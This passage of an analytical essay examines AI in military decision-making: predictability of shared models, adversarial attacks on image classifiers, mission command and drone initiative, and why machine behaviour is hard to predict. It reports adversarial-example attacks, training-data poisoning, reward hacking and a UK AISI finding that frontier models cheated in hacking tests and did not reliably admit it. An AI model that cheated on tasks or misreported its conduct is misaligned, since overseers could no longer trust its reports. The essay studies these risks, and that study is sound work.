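A commander may also become predictable by asking AI for advice. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* lists avoiding predictable results among the unsolved problems of using AI in military planning. The risk is greatest if the enemy can use the same model, which could easily happen with commercial models. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* mentions reports that Iran has used commercial models to find and target American bases.

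Suppose an attacker's staff asks a language model how to reach a bridge, and the defender has a copy of the same model. The defender describes the attacker's position as well as he can and asks for a plan 1,000 times, and 800 of the plans go through the marsh. He can then move his guns there without intercepting any messages. If the attacker asks for a less obvious plan, the defender can ask his copy for one too.

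The defender's guess may still be wrong, because he does not know exactly what the attacker asked the model, how many of the attacker's vehicles have broken down, or whether the commander takes the advice. But he can run the model repeatedly, varying the details he is unsure of. If it recommends the marsh in nearly every version, his ignorance of those details hardly matters.

Game theory offers the attacker a partial remedy. The table gives invented chances that he will reach the bridge.

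| | Defender guards the road | Defender guards the marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes the road | 30% | 90% |
| Attacker takes the marsh | 60% | 20% |

If the defender can predict the route, the attacker's best choice is the road, with a 30% chance of success. If the attacker instead draws lots, with a 40% chance of taking the road and a 60% chance of taking the marsh, his chance of success is 48% whichever route the defender guards. Knowing the odds and owning the same model does not help the defender unless he also sees the result of the draw. The attacker can therefore use a shared model to compare the routes, provided he leaves the final choice to a draw the enemy cannot reproduce, though most commanders would dislike having to explain such a choice to their troops.

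If the two sides use different models, the danger depends on how much those models resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave many language models open-ended requests and found that models from different companies often produced similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models gave answers that clustered around two images, a river and a weaver. But models that choose similar images may still differ in judgement. Jensen and colleagues (2025), in the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, put seven models through invented crises and found that some recommended escalation markedly more often than others. Neither test asked the models to choose a route of attack. A defender who consults another company's model may learn which plans are common, but it would be rash to leave a route unguarded because of the model's answer.

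### How an enemy can steer a classifier

A classifier is software that assigns an input to a category, such as "tank" or "truck". An enemy with a copy of a classifier can calculate how a small change to each pixel of a picture would affect the answer, then make the changes that push the classifier towards a mistake. In one demonstration, researchers printed a plastic turtle with a pattern that led an image-recognition program to label it a rifle.

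*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, an older RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, measured how much an attacker needs to know about an image classifier to fool it. The researchers trained a simple classifier that labelled 73% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker had the complete model. It still fell to 18% when the attacker knew neither the model's design nor the pictures used to train it, and instead built a substitute model, found changes to the pictures that fooled it, and used the altered pictures against the original. The test had ten categories, so blind guessing would have scored about 10%.

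On this evidence, keeping a classifier secret does not protect it much. But Zhang and colleagues caution that their model and pictures were very simple, and in this experiment they altered the pictures digitally. An army usually cannot edit the images inside an enemy's drone, so it has to put paint or printed patterns on a vehicle, and these may fail from another angle or in different light. They also do not hide radio signals, and the enemy may compare the picture with radar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such attacks threaten the US military less than academic research implies, and that an army can often hide its equipment more cheaply by ordinary means.

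Zhang and colleagues did not test decoys, which work by causing false alarms. If staff must check every detection, enough false alarms will use up their time or lead them to ignore the system. An enemy can also learn what a classifier mistakes for a target without having a copy of it. He can set out several kinds of dummy, note which ones draw fire, and build more of those where he wants the missiles to land. Serbian forces fooled human analysts and their sensors in much the same way during the Kosovo war of 1999. According to Phelps, they built fake aircraft and bridges from wood and canvas, added heat sources, and drew hundreds of NATO's precision weapons.

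A deceiver may be able to mislead an AI system through the public data it uses, without putting anything in front of a sensor. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system drew on secret signals intelligence and open sources. Homeland Security Newswire does not attribute the mistake to tampering, but an enemy who knew which public records the system relied on could try to cause a similar one, for example by planting false shipping documents. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that such weaknesses are not fundamentally new, but that interference will matter more as armed forces come to depend on AI to see and decide.

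Once the victim notices such a trick, it can be fixed quickly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that engineers would need days or weeks to develop a correction and could then install new software within hours, while retraining people would take weeks. They compare this with the contest over radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and gained from replacing its own quickly. They could give no comparable estimate of how long it would take to notice the trick, which they say depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often somebody checks the system's answers.

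## Initiative and flexibility, and whether a machine can be trusted with them

In the radar contest of the Second World War, each side tried to change its equipment before the other could adapt. Soldiers would say the side that was ahead had the initiative, but they use the word in two senses. A side has operational initiative when it sets the terms of the fight and makes the other side react. A subordinate shows disciplined initiative by acting without or beyond specific orders to achieve the commander's intent when the situation has changed.

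An army can have operational initiative without disciplined initiative, or the reverse. A force that attacks on a strict timetable may keep the enemy reacting for days although none of its lieutenants decides anything important. A retreating army has lost the operational initiative but may escape because its junior officers improvise well. Armed forces buy AI largely because they hope its speed will give them operational initiative. It is harder to decide whether a machine should have disciplined initiative, since that means letting it depart from its instructions.

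### Boyd's loop and tempo

The best-known account of operational initiative comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist. He described fighting as a repeating cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Orienting means working out what the observations mean. The side that completes the cycle faster can act again before its enemy has finished responding to the previous move.

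Suppose an attacker needs 30 minutes to notice a change, decide what to do and move, and the defender needs 90. The attacker strikes on the left at noon. The defender's reserve sets off towards the left at half past one, following an order that made sense at noon. By then the attacker has changed his plan twice and is about to change it again. Soldiers call this pace of action tempo, and its value depends on how it compares with the enemy's.

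Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that the popular reading of the loop, which emphasises speed, misses what Boyd thought most important. In Boyd's fuller version, orientation depends on culture, experience and earlier analysis, and it influences what people look for and which actions occur to them. In 1991, Iraqi leaders observed the fuel convoys west of Kuwait but misinterpreted and dismissed them. AI looks like an obvious way to shorten the loop because software can sort reports in seconds, but a faster loop would only have led those leaders to the same wrong answer sooner.

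Some scholars think Boyd's loop is too simple to explain much beyond air combat. Johnson defends it as a helpful analogy and does not claim that anyone has tested it rigorously. Less famously, Boyd thought that small units should work at a faster rhythm than large ones, but that the fast rhythm had to fit within the slower one or the force would lose its cohesion. Drones that choose a new target every few seconds may therefore gain little if the artillery and fuel trucks that support them still need hours to move.

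### Flexibility

Flexibility is the ability to quickly change plans and how forces are used when circumstances change. It is one of Britain's principles of war but not one of America's. A commander achieves it mostly through preparation, such as keeping some troops in reserve and having the staff work out alternatives in case the plan fails or succeeds early.

A flexible force may show no initiative if its reserve spends the day waiting for an order. Initiative can even reduce flexibility, because troops that a subordinate has committed on his own judgement are no longer available for other tasks.

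An army can also gain flexibility from machines without giving them initiative. If a drone can scout, jam and strike, its commander can switch it between these tasks by radio. The case for letting the drone choose its own task is strongest when the commander's order would arrive too late or not at all.

### Mission command from Prussia to the present

Armies met this problem with human subordinates long before they had radios. Their main answer is mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how.

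The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces mission command to Prussia. After Napoleon beat the Prussians at Jena in 1806, reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, promoted a method later called *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". A superior gave a goal, the resources and a time limit, and the subordinate made the plan. German regulations adopted the approach in 1888. Officers had to act on what they saw, even if this violated earlier instructions. Moltke called the advantage a commander expects from continually intervening in person "largely illusory", because the commander takes over other people's work and ends up with more than he can do.

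*Auftragstaktik* depended on habits that Prussian officers acquired over years. Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* cites the writer Donald Vandergriff, who calls the approach a cultural philosophy and says it was not a "ticket to a free for all".

American officers had similar ideas. In an April 1864 letter, Gen. Ulysses Grant told Gen. William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's resources as far inland as he could reach. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Army regulations of 1905 advised against detailed instructions when the sender could not foresee the circumstances in which subordinates would carry them out.

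The Marine Corps included mission tactics and much of Boyd's thinking in its 1989 manual *Warfighting*, and the British Army adopted mission command at about the same time. The US Navy and Air Force adopted it later. Kikuchi writes in *Mission Command in Networked Forces* that they did so partly because they expect China, and to a lesser degree Russia, to attack the links between headquarters and units.

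The 2019 edition of *Mission Command* appears to be the US Army's current one. It lists seven principles:

- competence
- mutual trust
- shared understanding
- commander's intent
- mission orders, which state the result wanted and leave out the method
- disciplined initiative
- risk acceptance

The US Army's *Understanding mission command* records that the 2012 edition had six principles; competence was added later. British doctrine has a different list, which includes trust, understanding and intent but also unity of command and freedom of action.

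Commanders who follow the US Army manual give some subordinates more freedom than others. They closely control the flight and landing of an air assault, which need precise timing. A pursuit needs less coordination and leaves more room for initiative. However much authority commanders delegate, they remain responsible for what their subordinates do.

### The bridge at Remagen

On 7 March 1945, an American armoured force under Brig. Gen. William Hoge reached the Rhine at Remagen and found a railway bridge still standing. The Germans had blown up nearly all the others. Hoge had orders to turn south and meet another American army, and his division's headquarters repeated them that afternoon. He sent his infantry to take the bridge instead. The Germans set off a charge that shook it but failed to bring it down, and the Americans ran across.

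Hoge knew that his superiors wanted to cross the Rhine, since the Allies could not finish the war in the west without doing so. They had ordered him south on the assumption that there was no bridge to capture. He also knew that if the Germans destroyed the bridge behind his leading battalion, its men would be trapped on the far bank and he might face a court-martial. He then reported what he had done to his division commander, who supported him, and that night the supreme commander, Dwight Eisenhower, approved the crossing.

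Hoge's initiative was disciplined because he knew the purpose of the campaign, judged that his order no longer served it, accepted the risk and answered for his decision. Reporting the decision promptly was also practical, because his superiors could not send more troops across a bridge they did not know they had.

The Americans were lucky that the German charge failed to destroy the bridge. If the bridge had fallen with a battalion on the other side, Hoge's reasoning would have been equally sound, though his superiors might have been less forgiving. His decision also surprised his own side. The Allied plan put the main crossing farther north, where it still went ahead more than two weeks later. But enough American divisions were nearby to hold the ground beyond Remagen, so the Allies could use a success they had not planned.

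### Testing a machine on the same conditions

Suppose a commander sends six armed ground drones to block a bridge by dawn. The order includes its purpose, which is to keep an enemy tank battalion from reaching a town across the river before noon. The drones lose radio contact on the way, and when they arrive, the bridge has already collapsed into the river.

They could stay, which would follow the order literally but probably achieve nothing. They could go back, since no tank can cross there now. Or they could move to a ford three kilometres upstream, where tanks can still cross.

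A good lieutenant would probably choose the ford, but he would first wonder who had destroyed the bridge. If the enemy did it, the tanks may not be coming. If his own side's engineers did it, they may have mined the ford too.

Competence is the easiest of the conditions to test. Engineers can take the drones to many rivers and check whether they recognise a broken bridge and find a way to the ford. But success at one task may not show that the drones can do another. An officer who can plan a river crossing can nearly always read a map, so a commander may infer the second skill from the first. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, gives an example of why this inference fails with AI. In tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task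 that a model three years older had solved. Nichols therefore wants commanders to certify agents task by task.

Shared understanding is harder to check. The lieutenant knows the order, but he may also have heard at breakfast that the engineers were loading mines. The drones have whatever map and list of friendly positions they received before the radio failed. A commander can confirm that the data arrived, but this does not show how the software will use it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers measure shared understanding only from the human side, mostly with questionnaires, and that nobody measures or defines the machine's part.

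The drones must also use the commander's intent. A simple program instructed to hold a map position would stay by the wreck. A current language model given the reason for the order would very likely suggest the ford.

But a statement of intent leaves out most of what a commander wants. The US Army advises keeping it to a short paragraph so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. This works because the soldiers already share training, doctrine and common sense about what the commander would never accept. The drones' commander did not write an instruction to avoid the neighbouring battalion's ambush site, because any lieutenant would ask about it. Engineers can write down more of this shared knowledge for a machine, but each addition brings the order closer to the detailed instructions that mission command was meant to replace.

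Trust between people is mutual, and subordinates take more initiative when they expect their commander to support them if things go wrong. A drone's initiative doesn't depend on such support, so perhaps only the commander's confidence in the machine matters, and even that is easy to misplace. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always stays close to the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might think it had become attached to him, when a quirk in its training had made it follow a familiar radio beacon. Such behaviour would be a fair reason to expect loyalty from a human, but only a reason to expect the vehicle to follow the beacon.

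No version of the drones can be held accountable for a choice as Hoge could. They can record what their sensors detected and which options the software compared, which helps investigators. But knowing he may have to explain himself also makes an officer hesitate before he sets an order aside. Designers would have to replace that restraint, for example with a high penalty in training for leaving the assigned task.

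### Judgement, support or command

Johnson doubts that machines can supply the judgement this case requires. He argues that AI models rely on patterns in past data, but war keeps producing situations without close precedents, and enemies deliberately change the rules. People can reason from odd facts to the most likely explanation, as the lieutenant does when he asks who destroyed the bridge. Johnson also argues that small decisions at the front can have large political consequences, so limiting AI to minor tactical tasks would not contain the danger. He concludes that AI makes human judgement more important at every level.

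Part of his argument is out of date, because he wrote in 2022 about systems built for particular tasks. A current model's output might well include the question of who destroyed the bridge. According to Nichols, the best models in 2023 had even odds of completing tasks that take a human expert four minutes, and that length has since passed 16 hours, the most that METR can measure reliably.

But in a long technical task no one is trying to mislead the model, as an enemy would in battle, so such results do not settle whether its judgement would hold up in war. Johnson is also a little generous to people in his comparison. He admits that human intuition produces biases and blind spots, and the Russian commanders at Kursk and the Israeli commanders on the Gaza border were surprised despite having both experience and warnings.

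In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) expect AI to support mission command without replacing it. In their fictional infantry company of 2028, software analyses the terrain, the readiness of the troops and past battles, and suggests where to engage the enemy. Platoon leaders then adjust the suggestions and give the orders.

Jensen and Kwon think a soldier could, in principle, give a swarm of drones an objective, a purpose and some limits, provided that the software shared the soldier's points of reference. The software could reply with an estimate of whether the mission was feasible. Officers acquire these points of reference by studying the same battles and playing the same map exercises. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to record such exercises, and the decisions people make in them, in a collection that both soldiers and machines can use.

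Training the software on a record of officers' decisions would address the missing common sense in the bridge case more directly than longer orders would. But a record of what officers chose does not always show why they chose it. It may also teach the software to repeat the answers that instructors like, and Jensen and Kwon contrast mission command with learning such "school-preferred answers". An enemy who obtained the record could use it to predict the swarm.

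Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, wants the armed forces to treat AI agents as subordinates. Commanders would learn what each agent can do, give it intent that suits its abilities, and develop trust by watching how it performs when they cut it off from headquarters. Humans would own all the risk, so that nobody could use an agent's actions as an excuse. Unlike a human subordinate, an agent has no career to lose.

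His evidence comes from dozens of agents he has run in his basement as a hobby since 2023. They look for underpriced computer hardware and buy it under his general instructions. He acknowledges that a mistake costs him only money, that nobody else audits the results and that they do not carry over to combat. The experience suggests that agents can work from a stated purpose without constant supervision, but it provides little evidence of how they would behave under fire.

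A sceptic could also object that calling an agent a subordinate changes nothing. Armed forces already certify aircraft, assign them to units and record their readiness without calling them subordinates. Nichols replies that the Army classes its mine-detection dogs as tools but still gives the dog teams missions. Here, what an agent is called matters less than the kind of order it receives. A commander can check an agent's actions against a fixed procedure, but an agent given only a purpose can surprise him even while it does what he asked.

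Nichols points out that if a thousand agents run copies of the same model, they share its flaws and may all fail in the same way. Human subordinates are less prone to this, because when one lieutenant misreads an order, his neighbour may read it correctly. In the bridge case, a flaw that sent one drone to the wrong ford could send all six there.

He proposes a cautious start, in which about half a dozen officers would each command a unit of agents for a year. Each unit would have ten humans, including a lawyer and a technical officer to certify the agents. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber work, without using physical force. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) similarly predicts that armed forces will use agents over the next few years for work ranging from logistics to offensive cyber operations.

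### Meaningful human command

Many governments and scholars have argued that humans must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. Hepworth and colleagues take this to mean that an operator can watch a system and step in. They think this demands too much supervision, because the enemy will jam the link and the operator may be too slow. They propose "meaningful human command" instead. A human commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the limits, and the machine works out the details within them. The commander keeps the authority and the responsibility.

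They illustrate the proposal with an invented story. A commander orders a driverless vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital and to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey, the vehicle must notify him and recommend what to do. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the best detour adds 7%. The vehicle messages the commander but cannot reach him. It takes the detour anyway, and he approves once he is back in contact.

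Hepworth and colleagues use the story and recent research to revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment. The table shows whether Bunker and Hepworth's group each thought a machine could meet the US Army's principles.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Depends on context | Yes, if the commander has grounds for confidence in the machine |
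| Commander's intent | Depends on context | Yes |
| Mission orders | Depends on context | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Depends on context | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The more favourable answers rely heavily on a fictional robot that behaves well because its inventors wrote it that way. The exception it makes is also an easy one, because the detour is only slightly too long, the soldier is stable and no other unit is on the route. If the detour had added 70%, or crossed a road that friendly artillery was about to shell, the right choice would have been much less clear. The commander would need to know in advance how far the software may exceed a limit when nobody replies, since otherwise his limits might not hold whenever radio contact is lost.

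The entry for risk acceptance is doubtful too. Software can estimate the chance of losing the vehicle, perhaps better than a tired officer could. But the Army's principle concerns commanders who decide that a possible gain is worth a possible loss, and in the story the human makes that decision when he picks one of three routes.

Even so, the proposal describes fairly well how a force might use machines it cannot constantly supervise. It would be safest for tasks like the medical evacuation, where engineers can test most of the likely problems beforehand and a mistake affects few other units. The drones at the broken bridge carry weapons and may encounter the neighbouring battalion, so their commander has better reason to tell them to wait.

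### Why headquarters may keep control

AI could also reduce human subordinates' initiative. Moltke could not watch his officers from a distance, but a general today may be able to follow a single platoon on live video. Johnson warns of "tactical generals", who use such information to direct small units from far away. AI would increase the temptation to do this by giving generals a clearer picture sooner, and a general may reasonably feel that nobody understands his intent better than he does. Junior officers would then get less practice at deciding for themselves, and would be less prepared to do so when the communications link failed.

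Johnson argues for this effect but does not measure it. The habit of centralizing control does not depend on AI. He quotes Gen. Mark Milley, who as Army chief of staff called the service "overly centralized, overly bureaucratic, and overly risk averse" several years before the current models appeared. When the Army was preparing its 2019 manual, Gen. Stephen Townsend said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to an article on a Department of War website. Officers whose superiors praise initiative and then check every detail will not expect better data to make them check less.

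The same data can help subordinates instead. In a 2025 thesis summarised in Air University's *Mission Command*, Lt. Col. Brough McDonald argues that AI can give scattered commanders a common picture, letting them act independently without losing track of each other. He too warns of a tension between autonomy and central control. The result depends largely on whether senior officers leave the decision to the people who receive the picture.

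Enemy fire may lead commanders to delegate. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* quotes an American general who calls Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts", because drones find large headquarters and missiles destroy them. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* recommends smaller staffs with AI support, in which people check the software's advice and take over if the networks fail.

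Burdette and colleagues concluded in RAND's January 2026 study that the US military should look for ways to use AI that take advantage of mission command, which is decentralised, as well as mass, deception and resilience against cyber attack. Their recommendation is not evidence that decentralised forces with AI have beaten centralised ones.

A force can also become centralised through its computers. Nichols points out that an agent may depend on a model in a distant data centre, an arrangement he calls "remote cognition". If the enemy cuts the connection, the unit loses the software's reasoning along with its orders. A smaller model can run on equipment the unit carries, but it will usually be less capable. An army that wants machines to show initiative when out of contact may have to accept that limitation.

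### The Chinese debate

Chinese military thinkers face a similar choice under different political conditions. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect...* (2026) finds that some researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) favour mission command because they expect future war to make heavy demands on commanders. Their view conflicts with Beijing's preference for central political control over the military.

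Kevin Pollpeter of CNA, an American research organisation, told Breaking Defense in 2024 that PLA writings on information technology were largely about pushing authority down to the lowest levels. He did not know whether this would happen in practice. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND agreed that some PLA authors expect AI to help front-line commanders make decisions, but said it was too early to tell whether China's military leaders took these ideas seriously. Officers can argue publicly in military journals for changes that their superiors might not allow.

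Other Chinese writers emphasise automation. According to Johnson, a 2022 article in *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, argued that AI would automate the observe-orient-decide-act loop for commanding autonomous weapons and that machines would increasingly replace human observation and judgement. It also stressed training and the link between people and machines. Nichols claims that China's military is testing whether AI can replace commanders whom its leader no longer trusts, though he gives little detail.

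Automation avoids the political problem only while the machine follows instructions closely. Software has no loyalties that could rival the Communist Party's, but if the PLA lets drones pursue a general aim when they are out of contact, it gives up control over their choices much as it would with human officers.

According to *How China Thinks About Command and Control*, a RAND newsletter of November 2025, letting Chinese subordinates make more decisions would complicate American planning and could lead to more aggressive, uncoordinated behaviour by Chinese forces during a crisis. American officers who recommend mission command for their own side have reason to worry that their subordinates, human or machine, could behave the same way.

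## What makes a machine's behaviour unpredictable

An officer who gives a lieutenant some freedom can guess how the lieutenant will use it from years of experience with other lieutenants. That experience is a poor guide to machines, which can fail, or succeed unexpectedly, in ways that no lieutenant would. The causes differ from one system to another.

### Technical, operational and outcome unpredictability

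The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of what "predictable" means for military AI. Diplomats had made the word central to their talks on autonomous weapons, but UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020) said there was still "significant ambiguity" about it. *The Black Box, Unlocked* separated three things that people had been mixing up.

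- Technical unpredictability is uncertainty about what output a system will give for a given input.
- Operational unpredictability is uncertainty that comes from the environment, the enemy and the other systems present.
- Outcome unpredictability is uncertainty about the effects of using a system, which results from the other two together.

A missile that homes in on enemy radars has low technical unpredictability, because engineers can describe exactly how it responds to a signal. But the officer who fires it into a valley does not know which radars will be on when it arrives, or whether the enemy has parked one beside a hospital. The outcome is uncertain even if the missile works as designed. With an image classifier at a headquarters, the uncertainty is mostly technical. Its surroundings hardly change, but its makers may not know how it will label a half-burnt truck until they test it.

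How predictable a system is also depends on how much detail the commander wants. He may be nearly certain that a robot vehicle will reach the bridge but have no idea which side of the wood it will pass, which matters if a neighbouring unit has mined one side.

### Opacity, unreliability and randomness

People often call a system unpredictable when they mean they cannot see how it works. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) calls a system opaque if it is so complex that people do not fully know what determines its decisions. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) calls a model opaque in practice if an expert could trace its workings but would not have time, perhaps because the developer replaces it every few weeks. It calls a model opaque in principle if nobody could trace its workings, for example because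 its internal layers have no meaning a human can identify.

An opaque system may still be predictable. Wood argues that soldiers need to know when a weapon will work and when it won't, and that they can learn this in training without knowing why. He compares advanced AI with military animals. A handler cannot explain what goes on in a dog's brain, but may know very well what the dog will do when it smells explosives. He thinks explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or investigate a new fault. They may even harm users, who could trust a machine too much because it seems to explain itself.

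This argument works well for situations the handler has seen before. In a new situation, past behaviour is a weak guide, and some knowledge of the mechanism might help. An engineer who knows that a classifier relies on a vehicle's outline can guess that it will misclassify a vehicle covered by a tarpaulin. Wood and Rebera accept that opacity makes it harder, perhaps impossible, to rule out certain behaviours.

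A transparent system can also be unpredictable when it interacts with other systems. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs to price the same biology book. One program set its price slightly below the competitor's, and the other set its price about 27% above. Both rules were easy to understand. But every increase by one program led to an increase by the other, and the price passed $23 million before a seller stepped in. Someone who knew both rules could have predicted this, but each seller knew only one of them.

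Unreliability is how often a system fails to do its job. A shell whose fuse fails one time in twenty is somewhat unreliable, but a gunner who knows the rate can fire a few extra. A vehicle may complete every mission and still be unpredictable, because it takes routes that nobody guessed.

Randomness is a separate source of unpredictability. A language model usually chooses each word at random, with some words more likely than others, so the same request can produce different answers. Nobody can foresee a particular answer with certainty, but a tester who repeats the request a thousand times can estimate how often each kind of answer comes up. Engineers can turn the randomness off, and the model will then give much the same answer every time, but they still won't know what that answer is until they try the request.

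### Inputs unlike the training data

A model will probably give a sensible answer when a new input resembles its training examples. Training does little to determine the answer to an input unlike those examples, but the model still produces one and may give it a high confidence score.

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a DARPA project in which engineers spent six days training a robot's detector on marines who walked around in front of it. The engineers then challenged eight marines to reach the robot without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a small fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight. This is an anecdote about one early system, and the engineers could have added somersaults to the training data the next day, but they would still have had to anticipate the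 next trick.

War produces unfamiliar inputs even when nobody is trying to deceive the machine. Colijn and Podar (2025) point out in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that armies change their uniforms and that the surroundings change as a war goes on. A classifier can therefore become less accurate even if its software stays the same.

Collecting better examples may be impossible. *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study of software for planning air missions, noted that air forces have flown very few real missions against air defences compared with the number of examples that modern training uses. Virtually all of those missions succeeded, so the records contain hardly any failures to learn from. Engineers have to use simulations instead, which leave out some of what happens in real missions.

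### Goals met in an unwanted way

In training by trial and error, the score is only a simplified version of what the engineers want. If the system can raise the score without doing what they want, training will reward that too.

The RAND team trained software in a standard US military combat simulator to attack air defences in highly simplified missions. The software learned some useful teamwork, such as sending in strike aircraft to exploit the effect of a jammer or decoy on a missile site. But the researchers found that changes to the scoring rule could alter its behaviour drastically, often in ways they did not expect.

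An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an attack destroys the missile site 60% of the time and loses an aircraft 50% of the time. Destroying the site earns 100 points. If the designers deduct 110 points for a lost aircraft, an attack earns 5 points on average, and the software learns to attack. If they deduct 130 points to make the software slightly more cautious, an attack loses 5 points on average. Staying at base scores zero, so the software learns never to take off.

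Colijn and Podar describe a worse case, in which designers measure enemy activity by the sound of gunfire and the weapon starts attacking building sites and fireworks. Their scenarios are hypothetical, and a designer who read this one would probably avoid the mistake. The RAND result is more worrying because the effect surprised researchers who were paying attention.

Current language models also take shortcuts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave five of them hacking exercises with clear rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five tried shortcuts or forbidden actions. They did so in 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the lowest rate, and 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the highest. AISI says the models did not reliably report the cheating when testers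 asked about it.

### Learning after deployment

If a system keeps learning in use, its behaviour can come to differ from what the testers saw. Wood and Rebera mention an extreme case, a system that can rewrite its own program while it operates. Investigators might later be unable to establish what code was running at the time.

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to pick up language from the people who talked to it. Some users sent it racist remarks. Within a day it was posting its own, and Microsoft took it offline.

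Fixing a weapon's parameters before use mostly prevents its behaviour from changing during use, but this works less well for an AI agent. An agent keeps notes as it works, and those notes become part of the input for its next step. After a thousand steps, it may be working from a history that no tester ever gave it. The agent may then act quite differently from a fresh copy, even though its model hasn't changed.

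### Many systems together

Emergent behaviour arises when a system's parts interact with each other or their surroundings, and it was not designed into the parts themselves. The Amazon price was a simple case with two programs. Four vehicles can interact in 6 pairs, and 100 drones in 4,950. Testing each drone separately does not test any of these interactions.

Suppose every drone in a swarm is programmed to stay near its neighbours and to turn when most of them turn. A flock of birds makes several drones at the front swerve. Their neighbours follow, and soon the whole swarm is flying away from its target, even though none of the drones is faulty.

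Designers often want emergent behaviour. In October 2016 three US Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over California, and the drones flew in formation without a leader or individual instructions. Each drone responds to its neighbours according to simple rules, which makes this possible and keeps the swarm going if some drones are lost. Designers try to get useful group behaviour without the kind that the birds set off, and they usually have to run the whole swarm to see whether they have succeeded.

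### An enemy who looks for weaknesses

Testers ordinarily try situations that are likely to occur, while an enemy looks for the one that does the most damage. A fault that appears once in a million random situations may never come up in testing, but an enemy who discovers it can trigger it every time.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the world's strongest programs for the board game Go. The program did not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength. It steered games into a rare kind of position in which KataGo failed to detect that a large ring of its stones was about to be captured. Human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer. Retraining KataGo to resist the attack did not remove the underlying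 weakness.

The researchers had a big advantage because they could practise against KataGo as often as they liked. An army can do the same only if it has a copy of the enemy's system.

An enemy could also plant a weakness in advance by slipping harmful examples into a developer's training data. In October 2025 AISI announced work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that this may be easier than researchers had believed.

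### Correct but unfamiliar solutions

A machine may also surprise people by finding a good answer that they would not have considered. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In the second game, AlphaGo played its famous move 37, placing a stone where experienced players would hardly ever place one at that stage. Some commentators first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

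AlphaGo had first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. The part trained on human games put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. The program chose it anyway, because its search and its training against itself suggested that the move would lead to a win.

Two games after AlphaGo played its unfamiliar move, Lee played one that the program had rated about as improbable, and AlphaGo replied badly and lost. In Go, the final score shows who was right, but a staff officer who sees a strange route on a planning screen has to decide whether to use it before there is any result.

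The AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020 are harder to interpret. DARPA had eight teams build software to fly simulated F-16 fighters against each other at close range, using only guns. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five of their fights. It often flew straight at its opponent and fired as the two aircraft closed. Training rules forbid American pilots from practising such head-on gun attacks against each other because of the risk of collision.

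This may be a good tactic that humans had excluded out of habit, but it may also have partly exploited the simulator, much like hiding behind bushes that block the view of simulated sentries but not real ones. The software received perfect information about the other aircraft's position, which a real fighter would not have, and a collision in the simulator killed nobody. The pilot flew better as the fights went on, but he still lost them all.

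Engineers have since moved from simulators to real aircraft. In December 2022 AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. DARPA reported that the safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over during the dogfights, but did not disclose who won. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. In 2025 the German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab let AI fly a Gripen E fighter in practice combat at longer range, again with a safety pilot. These flights suggest that engineers can keep such software within safe limits in planned exercises, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would fly against an enemy trying to confuse it.

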